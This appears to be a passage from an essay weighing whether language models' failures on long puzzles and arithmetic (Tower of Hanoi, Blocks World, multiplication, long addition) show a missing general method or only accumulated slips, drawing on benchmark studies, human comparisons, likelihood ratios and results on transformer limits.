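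People also notice and correct their own mistakes often, but not reliably. English readers overlook the missing verb, and Shanks published the wrong digits again twenty years after he first calculated some of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved a river crossing that broke the rules, but that is one example from an old model. The puzzle studies mostly score the solutions that models write, which doesn't measure how well models check solutions. A fairer test would give people and current models the same finished solutions, some with a single move altered, and compare how many errors each group finds.

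Care and written notes help people. In the eighteenth century, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne had two people separately calculate the tables for Britain's *Nautical Almanac* and a third compare the results. He dismissed two people for copying from each other, because the check depended on separate work. Researchers have tested similar aids on fairly recent models, and voting and asking for one move at a time can restore success on very long puzzles. The remaining difference is that people often write things down without being told, whereas researchers designed the voting and the records for the models. To test whether a model would use such aids on its own, we would have to make them available without telling it to use them.

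It is less clear whether models know when they have lost track. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro shuffled disks back and forth indefinitely. In the study by Igbinedion and colleagues, accuracy was lower when models remarked on the length of an answer, so those remarks may be a sign of trouble. But a model can remark on length without realising that its last move was wrong. A direct test would be to ask for a confidence rating every 20 moves and see whether it falls around the first error. The test should include people as well, because they are also sometimes confidently wrong.

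### Should a computer get the same excuses?

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (June 2025), Gary Marcus rejects the comparison with people for a different reason. He accepts, without citing data, that many people would fail with eight disks, and he calls this a weakness in the Apple paper's argument. But he answers that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. He compares them with cars, which have more stamina than people, and calculators, which don't make arithmetical errors.

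This is hard to dispute as a standard for a useful machine. A calculator that sometimes forgot to carry would be defective, even though people make the same mistake. But the standard concerns a model's reliability, not whether it has a general method. People may know how to multiply and still make too many mistakes to serve as calculators. Marcus himself makes the comparison with people when he says that models can't be trusted to run algorithms as problems get larger and less familiar, "just as humans shouldn't serve as calculators".

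His practical worry still applies even if the model does know the method. A model that succeeds with six disks and fails with eight gives what he calls an illusion of mastery, so users have to test every size they care about.

Marcus also argues that people often fail for lack of memory, and that a language model with gigabytes of memory shouldn't have that excuse. This does bear on competence, and he is partly right. A model can refer back to every move it has written, whereas a person working in their head forgets some of them. But a list of moves doesn't directly show where the disks are now. The model has to work that out, like a chess player who has a full record of the moves but no board, and gigabytes of storage don't guarantee that it does so correctly.

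### Giving people and models the same conditions

Differences between people and models can also come from how researchers test them. The clearest example again involves nested sentences. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the next verb than to the incorrect form.

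After "The keys that the man", the models almost always chose "holds" over "hold". The researchers then added a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet". When the added noun was plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", the models chose the right verb less than half the time. That is worse than chance, so they systematically favored the plural verb. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because the models stayed above chance on the outer pair, "keys" and "are", which is further apart.

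In an earlier experiment, people also made more errors on the long nested pair, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models had a shortcoming in recursive processing.

However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière (2024) reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* that Andrew Lampinen tried to make the comparison fairer by putting several example sentences in the prompt of Chinchilla, a larger model from DeepMind. Chinchilla then did better than the people, even in the hardest conditions. Millière and Rathkopf add that it could handle sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

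Lampinen also reexamined the human results. Even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. If so, the original comparison was between people who had already practiced and models that had not.

Chinchilla's size probably wasn't the only reason for its success. Millière reports that GPT-3, which is larger, did no better than chance in the same condition when given no examples. The examples may have taught Chinchilla a shortcut for choosing verbs, but a shortcut learned from shallow sentences would be less likely to work on deeper ones. The comparison between people and models is still imperfect, because the people read Italian and the models read English.

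Matching conditions can also remove an apparent human advantage. Millière describes a study by Jennifer Hu and others that used word probabilities to retest models on sentences the models had judged badly when asked directly. The models scored at or near the ceiling on most kinds of grammar, with the exception of nested clauses, where people were also near chance.

The Apple study had no human group on its puzzles, and we can't simply borrow one from the psychology literature, because the usual conditions are so different:

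| Condition | Typical experiment with people | Apple's test of models |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | The disks are in view | The model has to keep track of it in text |
| Illegal move | The equipment or the experimenter often prevents it | The whole answer fails |
| Practice | Smaller puzzles often come first | No practice puzzles, though the training text may include solutions |
| Measure | Time, number of moves and errors | Share of completely correct answers |

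Some of these differences favour people and others favour the models. A fair human version of the eight-disk test would give people the written rules, paper and a pencil, but no disks. They would have to submit a complete list of 255 moves, and one illegal move would fail them. Half the group could also get the algorithm. If many careful adults failed both with and without it, the models' results at eight disks would look much less peculiar. The same people should then try the 11-move river crossing, with the same materials and grading. If most of them solved it, people and models would differ on a puzzle with a short answer, so answer length would not explain the difference.

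## How far the verdict should move, and how widely it applies

A model can collapse on a long puzzle, fail early on a short one and still do well when it has to produce only one step at a time. To combine findings like these, we have to judge how strongly each favours one hypothesis over the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. Here we divide a finding's probability under a patchwork by its probability under a general mechanism with performance limits. We multiply the odds we started with by this ratio:

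$$\frac{P(\text{patchwork}\mid E)}{P(\text{general}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{patchwork})}{P(\text{general})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{patchwork})}{P(E\mid\text{general})}.$$

### A worked example with illustrative figures

Suppose we start from even odds and one model produces the three findings below. The probabilities are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| Finding | Probability with a general mechanism | Probability with a patchwork | Ratio | Chance of a patchwork afterwards |
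|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse on long puzzles | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 52% |
| Early failure on a short, unfamiliar puzzle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 77% |
| Success at great length with one step per request | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 69% |

The collapse on larger puzzles barely changes the odds that the general ability is missing, since almost any solver fails if the list of moves is long enough. Failure on the short puzzle triples those odds, because slips rarely ruin an 11-move solution. Success with one step per request then divides them by only 1.5, because a patchwork of narrow skills could also get many single steps right, especially if the prompt supplies the strategy.

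To see which guess matters most, we can change one at a time. If a general mechanism had only a 0.70 chance of collapsing on long puzzles, the final figure would rise from 69% to 74%. Lowering its chance of success with single steps from 0.9 to 0.7 has the same effect. But raising its chance of failing the short puzzle from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the final figure to 52%, which is close to the starting figure.

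So the result depends mainly on how often a model with a general method would fail a short, unfamiliar puzzle. Someone who thinks models often misread rules or lose track of who is on which bank will choose a figure above 0.2. Giving the model a record of both banks, as suggested earlier, would help settle which figure is right, whereas another collapse at 12 disks would not.

The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began 80% confident of a general mechanism would end up giving a patchwork a 35% chance. The calculation leaves out the possibilities in between, such as a model that has a correct method but doesn't always use it.

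The example is also simpler than the real evidence, in which the three findings come from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 failed the short puzzles, and GPT-4.1 mini made the million correct moves. Multiplying the ratios for these findings would assume that the models are alike in the relevant way.

### Why four failures may count as one

The models in the Apple study failed on four puzzles, but these count as four separate findings only if, under each hypothesis, failing one puzzle makes failing the next no more likely. If that held and each failure had a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a patchwork, the combined ratio would be $3^4 = 81$, which would turn even odds into a 99% chance of a patchwork.

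Suppose instead that the model can't keep track of a changing position in text, and that this makes it fail all four puzzles. After one failure, we should expect the others under either hypothesis. Each later failure then has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio for all four is 3, which puts the probability of a patchwork at 75%. In an intermediate case, each later failure might have a probability of 0.8 with a general mechanism and 0.9 with a patchwork. The combined ratio would then be about 4.3, and the probability of a patchwork would be 81%.

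The formula for accumulating errors in *A model of errors in transformers* fitted most of its eight tasks well, which is some evidence that the failures share a cause. If accumulating errors cause the failures on all eight, then after seeing a collapse on one task, we would learn little from a collapse on another.

The shared cause can also be trivial. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a paper from Baidu, describes a model whose score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half after further training. Because of a fault in that training, the model no longer learned to end its answers, so it often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The lower score made it look worse at reasoning. Fixing the fault raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

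We learn more from another failure when the suspected cause is absent. If we suspect that a model loses track of positions, a puzzle that shows the current position at every step is more informative than a fifth puzzle that doesn't.

### From one prompt to every model

Even a well-supported negative verdict may apply only to the conditions that the researchers tested. Each wider claim needs another premise.

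| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| This model fails under this prompt | The test was fair, and there were enough attempts to rule out bad luck |
| This model lacks the ability | No other reasonable prompt, reasoning setting or output limit would bring success |
| Models of this kind lack it | The untested models share whatever caused the failure |
| No model built this way can have it | The design imposes a limit that no training can remove |

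A model that fails under one prompt or setting can do very well under another. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, a 2025 paper, tested GPT-5's multiplication at two reasoning settings and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 scored 14.2% at the minimal setting and 97.8% at the maximal one. Someone who had used only the minimal setting could easily have concluded that GPT-5 can't multiply. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 20.6% to 42.2%, so GPT-5's success doesn't extend to every reasoning model.

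Argyle and colleagues ask researchers who report a failure to state the model, date, settings and complete prompt. With these details, others can repeat the test under different conditions and find out how far the failure extends.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This claim is cautious but broad, because "current approaches" includes many models they didn't test. To support it, they would need evidence that the collapse has a cause common to those models. Five reasoning models failed on the same puzzles, which is some evidence of a common cause but doesn't identify it.

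### What is proved about transformers

A proof about the design could support the widest claim. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks built around the attention operation described earlier. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do only a fixed number of calculations in sequence, however long the problem is.

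William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this limits what a transformer can compute without written working. If its internal numbers have realistic precision, it can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which wide but shallow circuits can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems with many dependent steps fall outside this class. But long addition and multiplication are inside it, so the theorem doesn't explain why models fail at them.

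Written working loosens the limit. The model can write down an intermediate result and read it back, so the number of calculations it can do in sequence grows with the length of the working. *A model of errors in transformers* cites proofs that this increases what transformers can compute. With unlimited working and exact internal arithmetic, some transformer could solve all of that paper's tasks perfectly, including the Tower of Hanoi. These results count against the claim that no transformer could have a general method for the puzzle.

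Even if a transformer can represent a way to multiply, training may not produce one that does. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two ways of training a transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. The fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on ten single-digit products, which the model has to combine. It learned to do this when training began with written working and gradually removed it, but not with standard training. According to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with two to 12 layers all scored below 1% on four-digit multiplication after standard training. The failure seems to come from the training method and not from a limit on what transformers can represent.

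### Blocks World from GPT-3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

We can also judge the inference by its record, because researchers have concluded before that an ability was missing and later models have been tested on the same kinds of task. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) found that language models fell well short at planning in Blocks World. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved 1% of 600 puzzles and a version trained to follow instructions solved 6.8%. Neither solved any puzzle with five blocks, the largest size in the test. Of 50 people who each tried one puzzle, 39 succeeded.

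The ordinary puzzles that o1-preview solved almost perfectly in 2024 had only three to five blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) then gave it 110 puzzles with six to 20 blocks. It solved only 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps, and the researchers concluded that its planning was still far from robust. It also recognized only 27 of 100 impossible puzzles as impossible.

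*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on new Blocks World tasks with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 without tools, and GPT-5 solved 21. The best of three specialised planning programs solved 29 within its half-hour limit. Across eight kinds of planning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 and the best program solved 234. In a domain other than Blocks World, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

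In its working on Blocks World, Gemini often took all the stacks apart and then built the new ones, the method mentioned earlier, which works for any number of blocks. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planning programs are still much better at finding shortest plans. They are also better in some domains where any valid plan will do. On Rovers, which involves managing resources, the best of these programs solved 34 of 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

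The early verdict was right about GPT-3, and it may still be right about models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model of this kind, solved only three of the 45 new Blocks World tasks. But the verdict was wrong if it meant that no language model could plan at this level. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati treat reasoning models as a new kind of system. This lets the earlier verdict stand, but it also means we can learn little from it about the models that succeeded later.

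### Multiplication since 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew a wider conclusion from multiplication. GPT-4 solved 59% of three-digit by three-digit problems, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers approached five digits. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 25 for five-digit numbers. If GPT-4 had made errors at a constant rate per single-digit product, it would still have scored about 23% at five digits, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the fall.

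The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems similar in size to those in its training but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included written working. This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned a patchwork, because the researchers controlled which sizes were in the training data.

Dziri and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that transformers could be inherently limited on such problems, because errors accumulate exponentially as a calculation gets longer. But as with the formula for slips, the length at which this becomes a serious problem depends on the error rate, and their argument doesn't rule out a much lower rate in later models.

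Later models did better. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, told AIhub that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled beyond nine digits. GPT-5 scored 97.8% in the numeracy test at its maximal setting. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got seven multiplications right in all five attempts. The largest was the product of two nine-digit numbers.

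That last result is weaker than it looks. The largest problem was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, a well-known curiosity whose answer could have been memorised, and the author doesn't report whether the models could run code. No model had solved it in May 2025, but the software had rounded the expected answer, so the grader may have marked correct answers wrong.

These two cases show how risky it is to infer a limit on transformers from a failure of current models. We can't use them to estimate how often negative verdicts are wrong in general, because people are more likely to remember the ones that later models overturned.

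### A failure that has lasted longer

Even models that did well at advanced mathematics had difficulty adding very long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models tested already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code.

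Two kinds of mistake can explain 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10.

The carrying mistakes looked like slips. Each borderline column seemed to go wrong independently with about the same probability, as we would expect from a noisy estimate near the boundary. The faulty adder described earlier would have failed at the same columns every time.

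The shifts were less random, and their frequency often rose and fell as the numbers got longer. Bie and colleagues attribute this partly to how models split numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, most often shifted a number by three digits. Some models therefore did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones, which a constant slip rate can't explain. The pattern looks more like trouble reading the numbers than a missing rule for addition.

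The instruction to write just the answer may also have affected the results. Bie and colleagues found no prompt that worked significantly better, and they argue that an intelligent system shouldn't depend much on the wording. That argument is reasonable for judging whether a model adds reliably, but less so for judging whether it has a method.

They also infer that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They tested no models from 2026, so the failure may not have lasted beyond the 2025 generation. In a more recent example, nearly all the models in the April 2026 puzzle study had failed at Checker Jumping by the fifth or sixth level.

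### What a rising threshold shows

The size at which models fail at multiplication has risen from three or four digits to nine or more. A lower error rate per step would explain this, just as halving that rate lets a model solve the Tower of Hanoi with one more disk. But a larger patchwork of training examples and special-case rules would also explain it, because it would cover more sizes.

To separate these explanations, we can compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar versions of equally long problems as models improve. If models are only making fewer slips, accuracy should rise on both versions. If the patchwork is growing, accuracy should rise first on the familiar versions, and the gap should remain.

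Corrêa and colleagues made this kind of comparison by replacing every name in their planning tasks with a random string. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 of the ordinary tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161, but with the random names DeepSeek-R1 solved only 93, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 142. So two models with similar scores can depend on familiar names to very different degrees. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, depended on them least, going from 245 to 231.

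In its working, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocks World, and never identified the other four. If remembered solutions had kept its score up, we would expect it to lose more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise, but it lost a net seven in each group. This is decent evidence that its planning doesn't depend only on recognising a familiar puzzle.

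*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compares how Qwen2.5 models of different sizes multiply. The small models were clearly more accurate on problems that appeared in a collection of text, which suggests memorisation. The paper also counts wrong answers that miss by a multiple of ten up to 100. It treats a higher share of these as indirect evidence of something like long multiplication, because the last digit is right.

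This second measure doesn't separate the hypotheses well. A model that estimates the size of an answer and finds its last digit separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for addition, would also make errors that are multiples of ten. Dziri and colleagues interpret correct last digits in the opposite way, as a surface pattern that a model can learn without doing the full calculation.

It's easier to recognise a general procedure when researchers control the training. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained two kinds of non-transformer network, Mamba and LSTM, on worked examples of five-digit addition. Using an external tool, the networks learned to add 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The examples had taught them the steps of long addition, but rules that cover only five-digit sums couldn't have produced this result. For commercial models, usually only the developers can run such a test, because outsiders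 don't know how long the sums in the training text were.
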